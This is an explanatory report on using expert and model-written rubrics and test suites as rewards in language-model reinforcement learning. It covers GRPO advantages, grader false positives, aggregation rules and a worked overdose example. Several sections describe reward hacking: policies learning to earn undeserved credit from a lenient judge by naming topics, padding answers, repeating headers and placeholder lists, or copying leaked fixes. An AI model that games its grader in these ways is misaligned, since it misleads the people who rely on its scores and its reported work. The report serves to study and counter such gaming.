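# Expert-written rubrics and test suites as rewards in language model reinforcement learning

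## Rubrics, test suites and reward hacking: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers the same question several times, a grader scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For programming tasks, the grader is usually a test suite, a set of programs that run the submitted code and report pass or fail. For tasks such as medical advice, the grader is often a second language model, called the judge, which scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question.

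Developers began with subjects where correctness is easy to establish, using graders that compared a final answer with a key or ran code against tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, the method got its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from the Tülu 3 training recipe in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular early in 2025. Later that year, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each field and a separate rubric for every question. By 2026 AI companies were buying rubrics and grading from doctors, lawyers and people in finance.

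No grader measures the purpose of a task directly. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team treats both tests and rubrics as "proxies for intent". A model in training can therefore raise its score in ways that don't help its users, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming. Researchers don't yet know whether models game expert-written checks less than checks written by other models or generated by programs.

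### How a grader changes a model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A common algorithm for updating it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy generates a group of answers to one question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the grader gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

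$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Training raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage. A cap limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The policy then answers a new batch of questions, and the cycle repeats.

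Suppose a policy writes eight programs and two pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all the answers earn the same reward, because the deviation is then small. If only one of the eight programs passes, its advantage is +2.65. This is useful if the program is a rare correct solution to a hard problem, but harmful if the program is broken and the tests missed the fault.

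The formula contains rewards and nothing about truth. GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, as Gupta and Joshi put it, mistakes included.

The formula is also the same whether the reward comes from a rubric or a test suite. One of the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has weighted criteria that include applying the right formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and showing the calculation. The reward is essentially the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A pass/fail test is a rubric with a single criterion of weight one, such as "the code passes its tests" or "the final answer matches the key", so the reward can only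 be 0 or 1.

Because of this equivalence, errors in rubric grading can be compared with errors in test suites. A judge crediting an answer for a criterion it does not meet is the same kind of error as a test suite passing a broken program, though the rubric error usually affects only part of the reward.

### When the check is wrong

A check can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

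Reward hacking has no agreed definition. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe it as exploiting loopholes in the reward to score highly without solving the intended task. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an older, stricter definition, in which hacking occurs when raising an imperfect proxy reward lowers the true objective. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the term for a policy learning to cater to the particular judge used in training, which shows up as a gap between that judge's scores and a stronger judge's on unfamiliar questions. The Qwen Team treats it as a special kind of false positive, in which the policy actively exploits leaked information, such as a copy of the solution found online.

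A study's definition of reward hacking determines which cases it counts. When a genuine but buggy attempt at a program passes a thin test suite, the result is a false positive but not a hack in the Qwen Team's sense. A long-winded answer that meets every criterion but is worse for the reader than a short one fits the stricter formulation well. The *Rubric Dropout* measure could miss it, though, because a stronger judge with the same rubric might award the same marks. The broadest definition, earning high reward without doing what the task intended, covers both cases. A gaming rate, the share of answers, episodes or credited criteria in which gaming occurred, therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the study used.

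A false positive in training changes what the policy does next, whereas in a one-off exam it only adds one undeserved mark. If the tests in the earlier example, where two of the eight programs are correct, also accept one wrong program, its advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while that of each correct program falls from +1.73 to +1.29. Training then reinforces the wrong program as strongly as the correct ones. The bug becomes a little more likely the next time the question comes up, and the same tests accept it again. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) calls this "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task".

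Random grading errors behave differently from systematic ones, because they have no pattern for the policy to learn. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes them in one number, $J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. While $J$ stays above zero, noise mostly slows learning. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments with random errors in code grading look fairly reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score fell only from 0.892 with both error rates at 5% to 0.869 with both at 30%. Swapping the two rates in that paper did not show that either type of error is worse in general. Gupta and Joshi do cite one coding experiment in which false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. The final score was 14.6 when false positives dominated, 16.0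 when false negatives dominated, and 20.8 with no errors.

Large differences appear when the checker's errors follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and tampered with an otherwise exact checker. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a certain mathematical notation, the policy dropped the notation and caught up. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word, kept its arithmetic mostly sound, and stopped improving early. When it accepted any answer containing "python" instead, the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi quote a final accuracy of 0.6% for this case, compared with 85.6% under the untampered checker. The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of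 the outcome, since false positives that are very rare at first can still lead to total collapse.

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, and naturally occurring false positives may do far less harm. Zhang trained small models for 400 steps on short Python exercises with a test suite known to accept wrong programs. In the main experiment, the flawed tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on unseen exercises the policy finished within 0.2 points of a matching policy trained on far more thorough tests. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow either. A persistent error is dangerous when the policy can find it and produce more programs that trigger it, which these small models apparently did not do in 400 steps.

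### The parts of a grader

A grader can fail in several ways, which need different repairs. In the bicarbonate example, the rubric's content might be wrong, either because 150 milliequivalents is the wrong dose for this patient or because the rubric omits a warning that any competent doctor would give. The content might be right, but the judge might mistakenly credit an answer that recommends 300. Or the judge might mark every criterion correctly, but the rule that combines the verdicts might be flawed. The six positive criteria in this rubric are worth 22 points in total, and the dose is worth 5, so an answer that doubled the dose and did everything else on the list would still get 17 points out of 22.

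Code graders have the same three parts in other forms: the tests, the program that runs them, and a scoring rule, which is usually that every test must pass. They also have a fourth part, the environment in which the policy produces its answer. Whereas a medical answer is only text, a coding policy may work for a long time inside a copy of a software project, where it can run commands, edit files and possibly find the answer. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* describes deleting later changes from the project's recorded history, because they could contain the official fix, and cutting off internet access where a task did not need it. Better tests would not catch a policy that copied the official fix from either source, because that fix passes good tests too.

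Other researchers use slightly different divisions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) separates the rubric generator, the evaluator that scores each criterion, and the rule that aggregates the scores. Gupta and Joshi list four points where errors enter: the reference answer, the step that extracts the policy's answer, the checker or judge, and any access that lets the policy alter its environment.

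Experiments can distinguish errors in judging from flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same answers and rubrics to the judge used in training and to a panel of three stronger models. The rubrics' content and combining rule were the same for both, so any gap between the two scores came from the judging. They then compared judges who had the rubric with judges who had only the question and the answers. If the first group prefers the trained policy and the second prefers the model as it was before training, that suggests a flaw in the rubric. The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, so the panel can still make mistakes.

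An expert author can clearly improve the content, since a physician, for example, knows which dose is safe and which omission is serious. An expert who also sets the weights helps determine the combining rule. Experts can influence the judge only through wording, because a precisely phrased criterion leaves less room for a generous reading. Knowing medicine, or how a program should behave, does not by itself stop a policy from reading a leaked solution.

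### Why developers pay experts, and what "expert" means

Software can test other software, but nothing comparable can tell a good financial analysis from a bad one. AI companies therefore set out to create such tests and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work consists of, according to a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). On one project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, several hundred people made up questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. One such task took hours. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate of at least $17 billion for the wider business of experts training models. By October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an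 hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Experts could instead grade the answers themselves. The Qwen Team considers expert review faithful to what people want and hard to game, but impossible to scale. For example, the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each, so grading 16 answers per question would take about 2.4 million verdicts in a single pass. An expert who writes a rubric or test suite decides once what to check, and a machine then applies it to every answer, but the expert no longer controls how it is applied.

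Studies do not always distinguish between three kinds of "expert" authorship. An expert-written check comes directly from the expert, like the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. An expert-edited check starts as a model's draft, which the expert corrects. This is cheaper, but the draft influences which criteria the expert considers, and a missing criterion is harder to spot than a wrong one. For an expert-grounded check, a model derives the criteria from a reference answer that an expert supplied. Most of the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* are meant to be expert-grounded, but Gunjal and colleagues use reference answers as stand-ins for expert supervision and acknowledge that a stronger language model may have written some of those answers.

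## From a written checklist to a training reward

GRPO needs a numerical reward, so training with a rubric requires scoring each answer against it. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, judged each answer against the question's rubric, and the training code converted the assessment into a reward between 0 and 1. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, trained for 300 updates on a single machine with eight GPUs. The researchers finalized the rubrics before training began, so any mistakes in them remained throughout the run.

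### Where the criteria come from

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians came from 26 specialties, and the National Law Review reports that they helped define what to evaluate, wrote rubrics and validated the grading model. The benchmark has about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

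*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries points, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* includes a conversation about insulin, for which physicians assigned five points to explaining why the patient needs it. The final score is the answer's net points divided by the total positive points available.

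Experts can still write criteria that are hard to apply. For *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed the rubrics of 200 HealthBench cases and kept only the criteria with a clinically meaningful distinction between pass and fail. They removed criteria about style, such as conciseness, and eight cases had no criteria left.

Writing rubrics this way takes a lot of physicians' time, so the large training sets mostly use model-written rubrics. To build RaR-Medicine, their medical training set, Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to be one sentence that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. GPT-4o also labelled each criterion as Essential (critical facts and safety checks), Important (key reasoning), Optional (helpful extras) or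 Pitfall (common mistakes). The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum requested, and only 13% of the criteria are Pitfalls.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer rubrics. The team, mostly at the Chinese car maker Li Auto, had models produce about 110,000 of them. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each draft criteria from the question, a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. Another step merges the drafts and removes duplicates. A model then studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles a particular edge case fast enough. Medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

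The last step matters because a question gives GRPO no training signal when every answer gets full marks. On the finished rubrics, even Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the models the team trained, averages only about 0.6.

When Li and colleagues kept the RaR-Medicine questions but replaced the rubrics with their own, the HealthBench score of a trained Qwen3-14B rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Models wrote both sets of rubrics, so the improvement must come from the procedure, the newer models behind it, or both, and not from experts. HealthBench scores don't measure whether the policy gamed one set more than the other.

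### One number from many verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Li and colleagues use the same formula but check criteria such as word counts with ordinary code. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, replaces the yes/no verdicts with scores from 0 to 4 and adds separate rewards for format, citations and use of search tools.

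In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with the answer and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{implicit}} = f(x, \hat{y}, \{d_1, \dots, d_k\})$$

The function $f$ is the judge, $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ is the answer and the $d_j$ are the criteria with their category labels. There are no numerical weights to choose, and the judge can let one fatal error decide the rating, however much else the answer gets right. But the judge gives no verdict on individual criteria, so nobody can see which ones produced a rating of 7. This makes gaming harder to study, because a researcher can't count how often the judge credited a criterion that the answer failed to meet. With only ten possible ratings, the scale is also too coarse to rank 16 answers without ties.

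Judging each criterion separately costs more, since the number of requests to the judge can grow with the length of the rubric, but the total can still be small. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run of 50 updates on prompts whose expert-written rubrics average 7.44 criteria. Each update used 32 prompts with eight answers per prompt, so the run required roughly 95,000 verdicts, and the judge (Gemini 3 Flash) cost about $12 in total. On the 81 prompts set aside for validation, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30.

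### Criteria that describe faults

A rubric can subtract points for a fault or add points for avoiding it. HealthBench subtracts them. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase their Pitfall criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and add 0.9 to the weighted sum when the answer meets one.

If the judge reaches the same verdicts either way, GRPO can't tell the two schemes apart. Compared with a penalty for committing the fault, a bonus for avoiding it adds the same constant to the points of every answer in the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The total weight in the denominator is also the same for every answer to a question, so it disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. (This assumes that no score hits a floor at zero.)

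A criterion's wording can change the verdicts or even reverse the reward. The instructions for writing RaR-Medicine rubrics require each Pitfall to begin with words such as "Does not mention". In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, the Pitfall, with a weight of −1, is failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too far and too fast. If a judge marked that sentence as met and the training code multiplied the verdict by +0.9, the policy would earn reward for leaving out the warning. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) uses a separate step to prompt a model to restate each fault as a criterion that makes the answer better when met.

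It isn't clear that negative criteria help. Li and colleagues reached 66.2 on HealthBench with positive criteria alone and 63.2 when they added penalties, so they dropped the penalties. They attribute the lower score to the judge, which is less accurate on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% on a HealthBench subset both with and without Pitfalls. They suspect that models write weak Pitfalls, because predicting the mistakes that matter often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. If so, writing negative criteria is one of the more promising jobs for experts, though a judge would still have to apply them correctly.

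### A wrong dose that scores higher

The bicarbonate question illustrates a possible effect of using a weighted sum. The patient has a base deficit, a measure of how much base his blood lacks, of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The usual formula for the bicarbonate dose multiplies this deficit by his weight of 65 kg and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The dataset's reference answer recommends far less, 150 mEq, for the first four hours.

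GPT-4o gave each criterion in this rubric a numerical weight, but for explicit aggregation Gunjal and colleagues used one hand-chosen weight per category: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The table applies these category weights to two answers invented for this report, with medical content taken from the dataset. The long answer shows all the arithmetic, explains the patient's values, mentions the risk of overcorrection and then recommends the full 780 mEq. The short answer recommends 150 mEq and explains in one sentence that correcting everything at once is risky.

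| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, 780 mEq | Short answer, 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part at first | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
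| Mentions the risk of overcorrection (Pitfall, reworded) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The long answer recommends more than five times the reference dose and gets the higher reward. A strict judge might give it no marks for the calculation, because that criterion also requires the answer to note the reduced dose, but the long answer would still score 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. It also ranks higher under GPT-4o's own weights, with 13 of the 22 positive points to the short answer's 9.

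GRPO's advantages then don't depend on how narrow the win was. In a group with equal numbers of the two answers, every long one has an advantage of +1 and every short one −1, so training pushes the policy towards the overdose, an error caused entirely by the combining rule.

GPT-4o's instructions defined an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but a weighted sum cannot invalidate a response. For the short answer to win with everything else unchanged, the dose criterion would need a weight above 2.0, twice that of any other criterion. A physician would probably see the need for that weight but could not assign it, because each category's weight is fixed.

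### Other ways to combine the criteria

One fix is to add a veto to the weighted sum, so that failing a critical criterion cancels the reward from all the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) does this. If the dose criterion had a veto, the long answer would get 0 and the short one would keep its 0.49. The paper's system can also reduce the extra reward for excelling on one criterion beyond a certain level, which discourages a policy from optimizing only its strongest criterion.

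In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and gave a reward of 1 only if the answer met every criterion. They were training a model to follow complicated instructions, and each criterion was something the user had explicitly asked for. The model trained this way averaged 58.1 on their benchmark, against 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. The benchmark uses the same all-or-nothing rule, counting only answers that meet every criterion. Even so, the partial reward did better on conversations with several turns (64.4 against 56.4).

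This rule would be of little use for the bicarbonate question, because both answers would get 0. It also works poorly when the rubric is long and the judge is unreliable. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one criterion in ten, at random. A perfect answer would then receive its reward 48% of the time with seven criteria and only about 4% of the time with 30.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) score answers with a method from exam statistics instead of adding up points. Testing agencies estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, taking into account how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. The researchers similarly estimate an answer's quality from the pattern of verdicts on the rubric's criteria. Across four sets of questions, their policy's average criterion score was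 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead merges 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broad ones.

A veto requires someone to know which failures are unacceptable, so it is an obvious place to use an expert's judgement. The statistical model learns each criterion's weight from the verdicts, so it could give little weight to a rare but deadly error if that error revealed little about the quality of most answers.

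### Gains on benchmarks

The simplest alternative to a rubric is to ask the judge for a score from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric-trained policies outperformed policies trained that way by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains rather than percentage points and come from implicit aggregation.

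GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this model scores highly. This is much less of a concern for multiple-choice questions, where the gain was also much smaller. However, the two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers trained separate policies for medicine and science.

Gunjal and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that helps show where the improvement comes from. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Training with a plain score from 1 to 10 gave a result of 23.9%. The result rose to 31.7% when the judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and was about the same, 32.0%, with model-written rubrics made without reference answers. Rubrics that a model derived from reference answers reached 35.9%, roughly level with the physicians'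 own rubrics at 34.8%. A reference answer or a model-written rubric alone therefore added about eight points to the plain-score result, and a rubric derived from a reference answer added twelve.

A single generic rubric for all questions did poorly. Its four equally weighted criteria were that the answer be correct, complete, concise and helpful in practice. Gunjal and colleagues attributed the poor result to the rubric missing the particular requirements of each question. In the bicarbonate case, a judge using the generic rubric would have to know the right dose to decide whether an answer is "correct", whereas the specific rubric includes the dose to look for, 150 mEq.

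That may also be why rubrics helped the smallest judge most. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the trained policy scored 22.0% under plain scoring and 26.7% under rubric scoring. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 25.3% and 27.9%. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since rubrics made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter judge (24.9% and 25.0%).

The labels ranking criteria by importance mattered less than the bicarbonate example might suggest. Removing them gave a score of 38.8%, slightly above the 37.2% for complete rubrics, while keeping only the Essential criteria gave 34.9%. On this benchmark, listing many criteria seems to have helped more than ranking them. However, a few dangerous reversals could easily go unnoticed in an average over 1,000 conversations, and they may not lower the score much on a benchmark that itself adds up points.

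### How developers use rubric rewards

At Meta, He and colleagues used a limited amount of expert work to set up a mostly automatic system. They hired experts through Surge, a data company, to write 1,645 test prompts with a rubric for each. For training, they collected several thousand more expert rubrics and used them to teach a model, Llama 4 Maverick, to write its own. Its agreement with experts rose from 0.639 to 0.790 on F1, which combines the share of its criteria that experts also listed with the share of the experts' criteria that it found. The trained model then wrote the rubrics used in reinforcement learning.

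Experts also helped train the judge by marking whether answers met each criterion and explaining why. The researchers trained another copy of Llama 4 Maverick on those decisions, which raised its agreement with human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Experts who label answers can therefore change how the judge applies every rubric, including those they didn't write.

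With this system, the policy's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1. It gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, and almost nothing on the older IFEval, where it already scored about 90. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the expert rubrics contributed.

*Rubric Anchors*, from the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University, has the same problem. Huang and colleagues collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, by models or by both together. Using about 5,000 training examples, they raised a Qwen model's average score on seven mostly open-ended benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5, with a small loss on IFEval. They found that using a single rubric could lead the model to exploit it, but that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. Because the average score reflects rubrics from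 all these sources, it can't show whether the human-written ones were better.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has Kimi K2 act as a critic and rank its own answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 compares its answers to open-ended requests in pairs, using several rubrics at once. Some rubrics describe the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some target reward hacking, and others, written by Moonshot's data team, cover particular kinds of instruction. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, K2 may weigh it against its "internal priors", so the person who wrote it can't know how much it will count. Moonshot tries to keep the critic's judgements sound by continuing to train it on tasks with checkable answers.

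The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach from chat to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and other artifacts. Tasks with verifiable solutions still get a rule-based reward, and grader models add finer judgements about helpfulness, level of detail, appearance and similar qualities. Moonshot gives these graders several alternative rubrics to reduce reward hacking and keep the policy from overfitting to one set of preferences. The report's account of training doesn't compare reward hacking under one rubric with reward hacking under several, so it doesn't show how well this works.

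## Answers credited for criteria they do not meet

Even a sound rubric gives the wrong reward when the judge credits an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet. The policy can learn to earn this undeserved credit on thousands of questions without seeing the rubric, by writing more of what the judge has credited before.

### A weak judge and a strong one

To measure how often this happens, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge on both medical and science questions. They kept the other training settings the same. The rubrics came from RubricHub, the large model-written set from Li and colleagues.

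The researchers picked the two judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors in both fields were undeserved credits. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly gave credit and 4.4% wrongly denied it. In medicine, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%.

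A rising reward during training can mean better answers or more undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just begun to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and both the training judge and the panel graded the answers. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

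$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

A credit is new if the training judge gives it at this checkpoint but did not give it at the previous one. Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 4 and 3. All three panel models reject the criterion worth 5, two reject the one worth 4, and all accept the one worth 3. Only the criterion worth 5 counts as exploited, so the rate is 5/12, or 42%. The researchers treat their rates as lower bounds because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it.

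| Field | Rate under GPT-4o-mini | Rate under GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria that no panel model marked as met. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

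The two-thirds rate leaves out criteria credited earlier, so it isn't the share of the policy's total reward that was false. It can also rise because the policy makes fewer real improvements, not only because gaming increases. Some new credits may be accidents, since verdicts can flip on borderline answers, and this could explain part of the steady rate under the strong judge. But the weak judge also gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, so the judges differ in the number of undeserved credits as well as the rate.

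HealthBench provides some independent confirmation because its physician-written rubrics were not used in this training. The policy trained under the weak judge improved its score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. The weak judge's training scores kept rising almost to the end, so a developer watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop.

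*Rubric Dropout* reports an even wider gap between judges, using the same weak judge and a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench-Hard, the difficult subset of HealthBench, the policy's score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Its score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

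The paper's remedy is to leave a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, this raised the score Sonnet gave late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, remained unreliable. In medicine, the share of criteria that it credited and Sonnet rejected fell only from 40% to 37%.

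### What the judge overlooks

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from their four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the judge's explanation with the panel's and described what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into types. The examples below are invented and use the earlier case of the patient who needs bicarbonate.

**Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** One criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq and a repeat blood test after four hours. The answer gives the dose but never mentions the test, and the judge marks the criterion as met. In most cases of this type, the answer omits an element in this way, and in a few it gives a list that is too short. The judge made these mistakes even though the grading instructions required it to return "false" if any part was missing.

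**Implied content counted as stated (34.6%).** A criterion requires the answer to explain that bicarbonate can lower the patient's potassium. The answer includes only the advice to "monitor electrolytes during the infusion". A doctor would know the reason, and the judge gives credit as though it were stated.

**A match at the wrong level of precision** accounts for 29.4% of all undeserved credits. For example, one criterion requires the answer to say that the first dose should correct only part of the base deficit. The answer has a paragraph headed "Correcting the base deficit" that uses the right vocabulary but never says how much to correct. Matches on topic alone, like this one, make up 21.1% of all undeserved credits. In most of the remaining cases of this type, the judge accepts a related but different concept.

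Matching on topic accounts for about a fifth of the cases of undeserved credit, so it is a real part of the problem but not the largest. It relates to a common worry that policies will write towards a rubric's keywords. The policy can't read the keywords, but it can learn that naming the likely topics often earns credit.

The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was similar for both judges, so a stronger judge apparently makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds. The percentages are approximate because models sorted the mistakes, and GPT-5.4 was describing disagreements that involved its own verdicts.

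### Knowing when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, which they compute from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers per question. Then they measure how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

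$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\,\right]$$

The function $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The result is normally negative, because the answers are more likely when the policy's prompt includes the rubric used to write them. The closer the result is to zero, the more the policy's answers from the question alone resemble those it would write with the rubric in its prompt.

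The gap kept closing through the last checkpoint under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it stopped closing or widened again partway through. The signal correlated closely with the panel's scores in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97), and the gap was always narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping where the gap was narrowest lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, while stopping where the training judge's score peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The benefit was therefore consistent but small.

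They also ruled out worse rubric-guided answers and longer answers alone as explanations for the closing gap. The panel's scores for the rubric-guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Answers grew most under the weak judge, to about four times their original length in medicine, but the gap stalled in those runs.

The signal is still based on the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric leaves out. This gap is serious because, even with the strong judge, frontier models grading without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model.

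### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate is accurate only if the panel of models judges correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored lowest, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the gap was only about four to six points. The answers in this test came from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy that had learned over hundreds of training steps what a judge will credit.

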